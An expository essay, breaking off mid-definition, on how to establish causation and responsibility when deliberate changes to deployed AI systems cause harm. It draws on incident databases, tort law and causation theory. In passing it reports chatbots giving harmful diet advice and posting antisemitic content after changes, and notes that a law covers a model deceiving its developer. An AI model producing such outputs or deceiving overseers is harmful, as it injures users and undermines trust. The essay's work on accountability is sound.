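# Assigning causal responsibility for harms from deliberate changes to deployed AI systems

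## What counts as a deliberate change, and what is being asked

Companies keep changing AI systems that the public is already using. They may retrain the model behind a chatbot, rewrite its instructions, or switch off a feature that some customers rely on. Sometimes unintended harm follows, and an investigator, a court or the editor of a public database has to work out whether the change caused it and who should answer for it. The methods for doing this come from two older fields: the philosophical theory of actual causation, which studies what makes one particular event a cause of another, and tort law, under which injured people claim compensation.

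A deliberate change is a decision by a developer or deployer to alter how an AI system already in use behaves, or what it offers. The developer builds the system and the deployer offers it to users. Sometimes one organisation does both.

### The forms a change takes

- New post-training. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a general language model behaves towards users: as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model first learns from example answers and then from reward signals that favour some answers over others. A new round with different examples or rewards produces a model that behaves differently, often under the same name.
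- A rewritten system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. A company can edit it without any training, as xAI did in July 2025 when, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, it instructed its chatbot Grok to assume that some media information is biased.
- A revised behaviour policy. This is the document in which a developer sets out how its models ought to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A revision does nothing by itself and reaches users once the developer trains, tests or instructs a model according to the new text.
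- A removed feature. The company leaves the rest of the product running and takes away something people did with it. When the companion app Replika dropped erotic role-play in 2023, users took it as the death of their companion, according to research that *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reviews.
- A withdrawn model. The company stops offering a model, and its users have to move to another one. OpenAI (2026) set 13 February 2026 as the date on which GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, while keeping it available to programmers who reach the model through their own software.
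- A supplier's upgrade. The organisation that supplies a system changes it, and the deployer may find out late or not at all. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one DeepSeek model name that stayed constant for nineteen months while the company put ten successive releases behind it.

Several kinds of deliberate change involve no new model. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes by layer: the model's weights; the surrounding system of prompts, safety filters, search components and routing rules; and the surface, where a chatbot may differ from the programming interface that has the same model name. They argue that governance rules apply mostly to the weights, while many changes happen elsewhere. An investigator who asks only whether there was a new model will miss many of the changes that could have caused the harm.

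A deliberate change counts whatever its motive, so safety fixes and rollbacks to an earlier version are both included. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a survey of how organisations respond to AI incidents, found technical changes to the system in 112 incidents (10.57%), and any of those changes could have harmed someone else.

The size of a change doesn't matter to an investigation either, although it does in regulation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on government use of AI, proposes that agencies give notice only of "material" model changes, those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act also has a threshold. A change to a high-risk system needs a fresh assessment if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended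 purpose. Both thresholds determine in advance which changes require notice or assessment. An investigator starts from a harm that has already happened, and a one-line edit that nobody thought worth announcing may have caused it.

### Meant change, unmeant harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, holds many cases in which somebody wanted the harm. One recent entry concerns a Taiwanese fraud ring that allegedly used voice-changing software on more than 20,000 victims. In other cases a system fails with no recent decision behind the failure. Incidents that follow a deliberate change are a third kind, in which somebody recently decided to change the system but nobody wanted the harm.

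One example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was promoting in 2023 as it closed its helpline. Researchers had built Tessa to choose among prewritten replies, but Cass, the company that operated it, later added a feature that composed new answers with generative AI. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa advised Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of seeing her screenshots.

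Cass intended the upgrade, but nobody intended the diet advice. A form with a single field for intent, like the intentionality category in the causal taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository, can record only one of these facts. Cass and NEDA also dispute whose intention the upgrade was. Cass's chief executive says NEDA's contract covered it, while NEDA's says the charity never heard of it and would have refused.

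A harder case involves Grok, which in May 2025 began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt (The Decoder, 2025). If an employee makes such an edit without permission, it is still a deliberate change, and the missing permission bears on who was at fault. An edit by an intruder would be an attack, which is a different kind of incident.

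Two months later Grok posted antisemitic comments. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a line that xAI had added to the published instructions over the 4 July weekend, directing the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's own explanation, that a software update on the night of 7 July unexpectedly brought old instructions back into use and ran for 16 hours. On that account, xAI released the update deliberately without intending to restore the old instructions. The update still falls under the definition, because a person decided to alter a running system. Since the two changes came within days of each other, a finding that a change caused the posts has to specify which one.

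### Four questions that people merge

"Who is responsible?" usually combines four questions: whether the change caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, whether anyone was at fault, and who should pay. An invented case shows how much the answers can differ.

A garden-supply chain runs a chat assistant that answers questions about its products. Customers complain about long answers, so the chain rewrites the system prompt to ask for short ones. It tests the new prompt on 500 product questions before release, and every answer in the test still includes the safety warnings. But answers to questions in Portuguese no longer include them. A customer who asks in Portuguese mixes two cleaners in a closed shed and ends up in hospital. The logs show that the month before, under the old prompt, the same question got the same advice with a warning. The customer is known to follow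 warnings exactly.

The change seems to have caused the harm, since with the old prompt she would have seen the warning and kept the two cleaners apart. It is less clear whether the harm was foreseeable. Anybody might guess that shorter answers would leave out warnings, but hardly anybody would have guessed this particular gap. Fault is doubtful because 500 tests look like reasonable care, though a critic would ask how many Portuguese speakers shop there. The chain may have to pay even without fault if its terms of sale promise to cover injuries from its advice, or if the applicable law makes sellers liable regardless.

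Suppose a rival chain makes the same edit without testing it, and its customer mixes the cleaners without reading the answer. That chain was careless and may deserve a reprimand, but its carelessness caused no injury for it to compensate.

Philosophers of law have drawn similar lines for decades. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart that separates causal responsibility (being a cause), role responsibility (having duties that go with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI adds a fifth kind, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation, which matters little when explaining a single event. Both lists omit foreseeability because it is a condition rather than a kind of responsibility.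 It helps determine whether someone was at fault, and often whether they are liable.

California makes this separation in statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the privacy group EPIC, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The word "modified" brings deliberate changes within the section. Defendants may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing *AB 316*, the bill behind the section, warned that courts may struggle with foreseeability and blame when systems behave in ways their makers could not predict, a difficulty the statute does not resolve.

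### The candidates

The developer and the deployer are the obvious candidates for responsibility, because one of them made the change. It can be hard to tell which is which. In the Tessa case, the researchers built the original chatbot, Cass ran and upgraded it, and NEDA offered it to the public. For the upgrade, Cass was the developer and NEDA was the deployer, regardless of what their contract said.

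A regulator is a candidate for causal responsibility if it orders a change, approves one, or fails to act on a danger it knew about. Users are candidates too, because they may ignore a warning or work around a safeguard. Their share is harder to judge because some of what they do after a change is an ordinary reaction to it.

Model behaviour is what the system did, such as giving the diet advice or making the antisemitic post. It is a link in the causal chain between the change and the harm, but whether the system is also a party is debatable. Porter and colleagues allow that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. They deny that it can have duties or bear legal or moral responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because it lacks consciousness or understanding. "The chatbot gave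 harmful advice" is true, but it leaves out the decision that made the chatbot give that advice. Identifying the behaviour as a cause does not absolve anyone else, since on Porter and colleagues' account an actor need only be a cause of the harm, not the sole or most important one, to be causally responsible.

### Where the findings go

An incident database records events in which an AI system was implicated in harm or, in some databases, near harm. McGregor (2020) launched the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. It is modeled on aviation, where investigators have pooled accident findings for decades and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database gives each incident one number and groups press and other reports under it. McGregor intended it for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers,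 and its *About* page now also lists public relations managers and the general public. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names the AIAAIC repository as the other prominent, actively maintained collection besides the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports so that policymakers and researchers can follow trends. A cause left out of the original record is therefore likely to be missing from the statistics too.

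### The order of work

Porter and colleagues point out that being a cause is a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, so causation has to be settled before blame. The whole process has six steps.

1. Fix the change, the harm and the baseline. The change needs a date, a content and a person or body that decided on it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the records that help, among them modifications made after deployment and the route by which someone approved them. Outsiders often have much less: of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, four documented behaviour changes version by version and two flagged the safety-relevant ones. The baseline is the situation with which one compares the changed system, such as the previous version or no system at all, and the choice can reverse the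 answer. Measured against the old prompt, the garden chain's edit put the customer in hospital. Measured against having no assistant, it may not have, since she might have mixed the cleaners without asking anyone.
2. Test causation: ask whether the harm would have happened under the baseline, and what to conclude if something else would have brought it about anyway.
3. Weigh the evidence for that answer. Logs and saved copies of the old version are the best of it. Even so, Ferrario and Hatherley warn of what they term update opacity, in which expert users cannot say why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one. An investigator may be able to show that behaviour changed on a certain day and have no idea why.
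4. Ask about foreseeability, meaning what the people who approved the change knew or could have found out. This has to wait until the harm and its route are clear, or hindsight will fill in both.
5. Divide responsibility among the parties whose acts were causes.
6. Write the record, with the change in it. The AI Incident Database files the Tessa case, in *Report 3128* (2023), under a title about a chatbot that gives unauthorized diet advice. Nobody skimming a list of titles would learn that there had been an upgrade.

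## What incident databases record about cause

An editor could easily add the missing upgrade to the Tessa record's title. A bigger obstacle is that most incident taxonomies have no field for recording that someone changed the system. There is also the prior question of whether a change that worked exactly as the company intended can count as an incident.

### Does a change that worked count?

Suppose a company removes a feature from a chatbot without any malfunction, and some of the people who relied on the feature become seriously depressed. Definitions of an incident differ on whether this counts.

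The AI Incident Database would probably include a harm from the removal of a chatbot feature. Its definition requires an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". To apply that term, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This tests for a but-for cause, one without which the harm would not have happened. The removal passes because without the chatbot there would have been no feature to lose. But the test compares what happened with a world without the system, while an investigator of a deliberate change needs a comparison with a world that kept the previous version. An editor can therefore apply the test correctly without considering the change.

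Other rules in the guide could also keep the removal out of the database. Atherton and McGregor exclude routine downtime unless a source documents a consequence beyond inconvenience. They also list "disabling a feature" as a response to an incident, along with fines, recalls and apologies, and a response does not automatically open a new record. These rules are sensible, since a database that logged every discontinued product would be of little use. But if a response harms someone, that harm gets its own record only if an editor notices it.

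The OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues present alongside the others, covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and it must have happened. Retraining a model is development and running the new version is use, so a change that worked as intended can qualify if it leads to harm. Switching a system off is neither development nor use, at least in the ordinary sense of those words.

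The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which Article 73 requires to be reported within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. The definition begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". A change that worked as intended is not a malfunction, so it would be covered only if it counts as an "incident", a word that Sidhu and colleagues point out the Act never defines. The harm to the depressed users' health would also have to be serious.

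California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models, defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that it excludes almost all harms from deliberate changes. The term covers unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that ends in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that kills or injures; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A change that the company approved is excluded unless it results in a catastrophe. The Grok edit that xAI called unauthorised would not have qualified either, because it changed the system prompt and not the weights. New York has adopted the same definition. The absence of an official report is therefore very weak evidence that a change did no harm.

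### The fields for cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues divide these taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm. They add that none covers the whole database.

The MIT causal taxonomy belongs to the first group and has three fields. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines "entity" as whoever or whatever the source presents as the main cause of the risk, "intent" as whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" as whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Simon Mylius produced the labels automatically, and the page's total is 988 incidents.

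- Entity: AI for 699 incidents, Human for 281, Other for 8. "Human" covers a developer who picks poor training data, a designer with malicious aims and a user who misuses the product. "AI" covers harmful content that a system generates, so Tessa's diet advice would fit there, and Cass's upgrade would drop out of the record.
- Intent: Unintentional for 560, Intentional for 416, Other for 12.
- Timing: Post-deployment for 958. Harm on the day of launch and harm on the night after an update get the same value, which makes the field nearly worthless for finding deliberate changes.

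The scheme's designers built it to classify risks, and others later applied it to incidents, which is why its wording refers to how a source "presents" a cause. A label therefore records a press account of the cause rather than a finding about it.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is the most careful of the schemes about evidence. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes separate fields for the system's goal, its technology and its technical failure. Annotators mark each label as known or potential, attach the passage that supports it, and may add comments. The most common known failures are generalization failure (68 incidents) and unsafe exposure or access (47). One example of a failure cause is concept drift, in which the world changes and no longer matches the data a system learned from, whereas in a deliberate change the system itself changes. GMF has no field for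 who made a decision, and a removal that went to plan involves no technical failure to record, although an annotator could mention the decision in a comment.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made the remaining two. Its early scheme, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, is the only one of these with a "party responsible" field. The field takes up to three names, chosen by who had operational control over the system or control over those who did. For Tessa, that would be Cass and perhaps NEDA, depending on their disputed contract. A regulator that can order a company to stop also has a kind of control, though annotators might hesitate to name it. Because the criterion concerns a party's position rather than its conduct, it would pick out the same company whether that company had rewritten the system the night before or left it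 alone for years.

CSETv0 also has a field called "causative factors within AI system", which records ways a system can go wrong. Annotators chose specification (the behaviour did not match what the designer or operator really wanted) for 45 incidents, robustness (the system could not safely handle its inputs or surroundings) for 35, and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control the system) for 16.

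The later version concentrates on harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires an entity that suffered it, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link from the harm to the consequences of that system's behaviour. Users of a chatbot that starts refusing requests can meet this test, because refusing is a behaviour. If the company shuts the chatbot down, there is no behaviour to link to the harm, so the people who miss it may have no "AI harm" in CSET's sense. Other questions cover whether the incident happened during a test. They are written as if testing comes before deployment, but a company that tries an update on a tenth of its existing users is testing and deploying at the same time.

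Official reporting forms have similar gaps. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves root causes to the final report. A company whose removal went as planned could truthfully answer "nothing" to the first question. The OECD's framework offers a choice between direct cause and contributing factor, and its categories include overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A competent, authorised decision with bad results fits none of those three categories.

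### Two records of one week at Replika

The AI Incident Database has two entries on Replika with the fields filled in. In early February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and paying users found that their companions forgot things and refused sexual advances. Entry 491, *Replika's AI Experience Reportedly Lacked Protection for Minors, Resulting in Data Ban*, covers the order, and entry 474, *Users Reported Abrupt Behavior Changes of Their AI Replika Companions*, covers the changes in the companions. Each entry rests on a single report, and its MIT labels are machine-generated.

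| Field | Entry 474 (the change) | Entry 491 (the order) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident date | 3 February 2023 | 2 February 2023 |
| Alleged deployer | Replika | Replika |
| Alleged harmed parties | Replika; Replika users | Minors; privacy; minors in Italy |
| Entity | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Risk subdomain | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content |

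"Human" in entry 474 could refer to the company that altered the chatbot, the regulator that had issued its order the day before, or the users who had formed the attachments. MIT's definition of the label covers both human design and human misuse, so it doesn't settle which. As with Tessa, "Intentional" fits the decision to alter the chatbot but, so far as the entry shows, not the harm. The text of subdomain 5.1 is about users who anthropomorphize, trust or rely on AI systems and become dependent on them.

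Overreliance may have been the nearest fit, since people's attachment was a real condition of the harm and MIT's list has no subdomain for a company that withdraws something people depend on. But together, the labels imply that some people deliberately became too attached to a chatbot. CSETv1 could have provided a second classification, but the only CSETv1 field the entry displays is the incident number.

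The labels can also change after the events they describe. Entry 491 in the AI Incident Database, about events in February 2023, had the overreliance label too in an older copy, before it was changed to toxic content. Anyone who counts these labels should therefore note the date of the count.

Very little connects entries 474 and 491. The page for 474 lists four "similar incidents": CNET's AI-written articles, unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and a Chinese worker whose employer allegedly fired him after software predicted he would resign. It does not list 491, whose own page suggests no similar incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Replika chatbot* page, which collects incidents that implicate the system, lists 491 and a later entry about privacy in romance apps. It omits 474, which has no implicated system on file. Both entries name the company, but Atherton and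 McGregor warn that sharing an entity shows only a common context.

Their guide lets editors mark two events as related when they share an actor or a response but are not versions of the same event. Marking them this way does not imply that one caused the other. The two Replika entries seem to clearly meet these criteria, yet neither page displays the link. Nobody could currently use the structured data to find out how often a regulator's order came shortly before a harmful change.

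The records have no field for the regulator either. The core fields are developer, deployer, harmed parties and implicated systems, so the Italian authority appears in the description of incident 491 but in none of its entity fields. The same authority's order against OpenAI has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, *ChatGPT Reportedly Banned by Italian Authority*. That headline is about the ban, although Atherton and McGregor would now class a regulator's action as a response to whatever harm prompted it.

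### How the OECD monitor explains a removal

In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a language model writes a summary of each event and a short explanation of why it counts as an incident or hazard. These texts are the closest the monitor comes to a statement of cause, but the OECD asks readers not to report them as its official view. The other fields cover industry, harm type, affected stakeholders, business function and the system's task.

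The explanation in the OECD's *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* states that the developers removed adult content and that this led to distress and grief. To fit the event to the definition, however, it concludes that the system's "use" led directly to the harm. The OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* is a second entry for the same change, so anyone counting entries would count the removal twice. Its summary adds that regulatory concerns partly prompted the removal, but its explanation again attributes the harm to the system's use, along with its "interaction design". A third Replika entry, the OECD's *Italian Regulator Fines Replika for Data Privacy Failures* (2025), is about a €5 million penalty.

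In July 2026, new Chinese rules on emotional manipulation took effect and several companies closed their AI companion services, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. The OECD's entry, *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress*, gives two different causes for the users' distress. Its summary attributes the distress to the abrupt removal of the companions. Its explanation says the AI systems themselves caused "emotional harm and manipulation", which led to "mourning by users", and treats the shutdowns as confirmation that the harm was real. An app may manipulate people and its removal may then hurt them, but these are separate harms with separate causes, and the entry uses users' grief at losing a companion as proof that the companion had harmed them.

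An entry from the previous year, the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash* (2025), also reports that platforms' removals caused distress, but then attributes the harm to the chatbots' use. The definition probably explains much of this. It requires an event to come from the development, use or malfunction of a system, so a model that must justify an entry about a shutdown will cite "use".

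### Half of all incidents, or four in a hundred

The MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker reports that about half of incidents were intentional. In CSETv0, annotators marked 4 of 100 incidents as "deliberate or expected", 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear, which doesn't necessarily contradict the tracker's figure.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. The tracker's most common system purpose is deepfake video generation and its largest risk domain is malicious actors, and a fraudster who fakes a video generally intends the outcome. Many of CSETv0's hundred incidents involve Google, Amazon or Tesla, and many involve recommendation engines or autonomous driving. The mix of incidents affects the results even within one labeling scheme. In the set of 988 incidents, 416 (42%) have the MIT label "intentional".

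The two fields also record different things: the MIT field records whether the outcome was expected, while CSETv0's records whether the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it expected. Under CSETv0's wording, the Replika removal is "deliberate or expected" because the chatbot did what the company had set it to do, even if the grief surprised the company. Tessa's diet advice is an "accident" because the chatbot did something Cass had not planned. Both harms followed a deliberate change, but they get opposite labels. Neither total can be used to work out how many incidents followed a deliberate change.

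The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident view* lists possible causes that the tracker's model has identified for each incident, and a deliberate change to the system could appear there. However, the model works from the same press reports. The MIT team says its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises treating the patterns as indicative.

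### Who answers afterwards

The databases are better at recording what people did after an incident than what caused it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka of Cambridge University analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, with their 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by developer, deployer and harmed group, then closely read the 48 incidents that had at least one report tagged as a "response", 163 responses in all. Editors were supposed to use that tag for official statements by the developer or deployer, but only 5 of the 163 qualified. Most of the rest were reactions from victims, parents, police or legislators, or a company's answers to a journalist.

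The three researchers found that incidents were more likely to have a response when nobody knew whose system was involved. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. The share in which one organisation was both developer and deployer fell from 45% of all incidents to 33% of those with a response. Most of the incidents with unknown parties involved deepfakes, and people seem to have demanded new laws because there was nobody to hold to account. Only 48 incidents had a response, and editors applied the tags loosely, so these figures are better evidence about public anger than about corporate conduct.

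In their replies, companies often blamed someone else. When a sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson noted that customers could tailor the model themselves. This was a claim about who last changed the model, but it appeared only as a press quotation. Google issued one of the five official statements after its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, possibly because the company had overcorrected for earlier bias. Google admitted the inaccuracies, but the researchers found that none of the official statements explained what the companies had learned or would do differently.

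In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded by hand the causes of 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two of them recorded the type of output, who suffered, the harm, and every "sociotechnical failure mode" that applied. They trained together on a tenth of the data, coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Where a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case.

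Failures of use were assigned 301 times, failures of development and evaluation 118 times, failures of design 112 times and failures of release 9 times. Malicious use alone accounts for 198. Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Harm to people who were using the system, such as Tessa's and Replika's users, came most often from development failures, most commonly hallucination.

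Two features of the study's design bias these numbers towards attributing harm to users. The coding scheme defines a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which tends to place the failure with whoever acted last. Its stages run from design through development and release to use, with no stage for updates to a product already on sale. Li and colleagues call their analysis strictly correlative because press reports rarely support a causal claim. Their closest category to harmful changes is "failure of safety guardrails", with 13 incidents, but that total combines safety features that created a new problem with those that simply failed.

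## Testing whether the change caused the harm

Anyone investigating a single incident has to work out for themselves what caused the harm. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several tests for causation, and an investigator can start with the simplest and move to the next only when that one doesn't work.

### Compared with what?

All of these tests need a baseline. The invented garden-supply chain has at least three possible baselines: the old prompt, a better-tested version of the new one, and no assistant at all. Suppose the customer had already learned from a neighbour how to mix the two cleaners, and asked the assistant only whether the mixture would remove moss.

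| Baseline | What she would have had | Hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version (the old prompt) | Advice with a warning, which she would have followed | No |
| Better-tested version (the short prompt after wider testing) | A warning if the extra tests were in Portuguese, none if they were all in English | Depends on the tests |
| No system | The neighbour's recipe and no warning | Yes |

Depending on the comparison, the edit caused the injury, may have caused it, or did not, even though nobody disputes the facts. Comparing the edit with the old prompt measures the effect of the decision to change the system. Comparing it with a better-tested prompt measures the effect of any carelessness in how the chain made the change. Comparing it with no system measures the effect of offering an assistant at all.

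For a deliberate change, the previous version should be the default baseline, because the investigator is examining the decision to depart from it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) offers some philosophical support for this. It discusses the idea that a system's state at some starting time is its default, so departures from that state are the natural candidates for causes.

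Whether better testing would have prevented the harm is a separate question that bears on fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts occasionally (and inconsistently) refuse liability when the harm depended on the defendant's act but not on the aspect of the act that made it culpable. If the garden chain tested too little, but more testing of the same kind would still have missed the gap in Portuguese, then the edit caused the injury but the inadequate testing did not.

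The previous version can also be unrealistic as a baseline. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the deployer could not have kept it, so the sensible comparison is with whatever the deployer could have used instead. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) makes a similar point about pollution. If a factory can only switch its discharge on or off, the only alternative to the amount it discharged is nothing, but if it controls the flow, every amount in between is also an alternative. An investigator should consider only baselines that were real options for the party.

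### The but-for test

The but-for test is the dominant test of causation in tort and criminal law. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law reproduced by Open Casebook, adopts it as the basic rule. To apply the test to a change, the investigator replaces the changed system with the baseline, holds fixed everything that did not depend on the change, and determines whether the harm would still have happened.

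The but-for test is easy to apply to Tessa. Before the upgrade, the chatbot could only choose among prewritten replies, so unless one of them contained the diet advice, the upgrade was a but-for cause of that advice. NEDA's decision to promote the chatbot was also a but-for cause. The test often identifies many causes and does not rank them.

If a harm would not have happened without a positive act such as an update, that is normally enough to establish causation. Finding that the harm would have happened anyway is a much less reliable way to rule causation out, because in two kinds of case this is true even though the change was a cause.

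One case the but-for test gets wrong is overdetermination, in which more causes were present than were needed. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. There would still have been a fire without one or the other, so by the but-for test neither caused it.

The same thing can easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a wellbeing app gives users in crisis a phone number. The supplier's filter detects the crisis and the deployer's system prompt contains the number, so users get it only if both are in place. On the same night, without consulting each other, the supplier switches off the filter and the deployer removes the number from the prompt. Users in crisis no longer get the number, and each company can correctly say that restoring its own part alone would not have changed that.

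Courts generally reject the defence that the harm would have happened anyway when each party's act did harm directly, as the arsonist's did. Section 27 of the Restatement, which the Petrie-Flom Center traces to the *Anderson* case, treats several acts as factual causes if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. The two companies are in a different position, because each removed a safeguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when several parties remove safeguards and any one removal would have been enough for the harm, courts mostly, though not always, hold none of them liable. An investigator still needs to know whether the two changes were causes.

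The other kind is preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before a backup cause can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

For an AI system, the backup cause is often a scheduled update. For example, a clinic's administrator manually switches its medication chatbot to a new model that leaves out maximum doses. This cancels an automatic update that would have installed the same model at midnight. In the morning, a patient takes too much. The supplier would have changed the model anyway, but that is no defence for the administrator, at least if courts treat this like other preemption cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports liability for the preempting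 factor but not the preempted one.

### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for these cases from an earlier idea of Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

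The investigator lists the conditions that actually held, picks a set of them that was enough to produce the harm, and checks whether the set would still have been enough without the change being tested. In the wellbeing app, a user in crisis and a switched-off filter together guarantee that no number appears. A user in crisis alone does not guarantee this, so the supplier's change was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the trimmed prompt, so the deployer's change was also a cause.

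According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright calls this weak necessity, meaning that the candidate must be necessary within one sufficient set, even if other sufficient sets exist. Strong necessity is but-for dependence. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), Wright writes that academics generally accept NESS and that courts that learn of it increasingly accept it. The abstract of a 2023 paper by Wright, on Private Law Theory, lists the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among these courts.

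The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". In a case that both Wright and Halpern discuss, Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it seem sufficient for death, and the poison is necessary to that set, so Claire counts as a cause of a death by shooting. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the smaller set was already sufficient, because Pamela dies whether or not she is alive at that moment. If her being alive belongs in the set, it is hard to see why her lack of immunity or the absence of an antidote does not.

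*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* answers the complaint by formally defining when a set of conditions is sufficient. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already shown that a definition modelled on NESS agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that held in every example Halpern and Pearl had considered. So the choice between the two definitions matters less than whether the investigator has written down how the parts of the situation affect one another.

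### The Halpern–Pearl account

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition of causality in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). All three versions start from a model of the situation.

A model M consists of exogenous variables, endogenous variables and structural equations. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous variables, which the investigator takes as given. A particular setting of them is called a context, u. The equations determine the endogenous variables, and only these can be causes or effects. Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so forcing a variable to a new value changes its effects but not its causes.

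The clinic needs four endogenous variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the administrator switches the model by hand.
- R: an automatic update is waiting.
- B: the automatic update installs the model.
- H: the patient gets an answer without the maximum dose.

The equations are B = R × (1 − A), since the update runs only if nobody has switched by hand, and H = max(A, B), since either the manual switch or the update leads to the bad answer. In the actual context A = 1 and R = 1, so B = 0 and H = 1.

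The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u, and [X ← x′] φ means that φ would be true if someone set X to x′. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, X = x, where X may be one or more variables, is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate and the harm both really happened.
- AC2(aᵐ): there is a set of variables W and an alternative setting x′ such that, if (M, u) ⊨ (W = w), then (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, the harm goes away once the candidate changes, provided that some other variables (possibly none) stay at the values they actually had.
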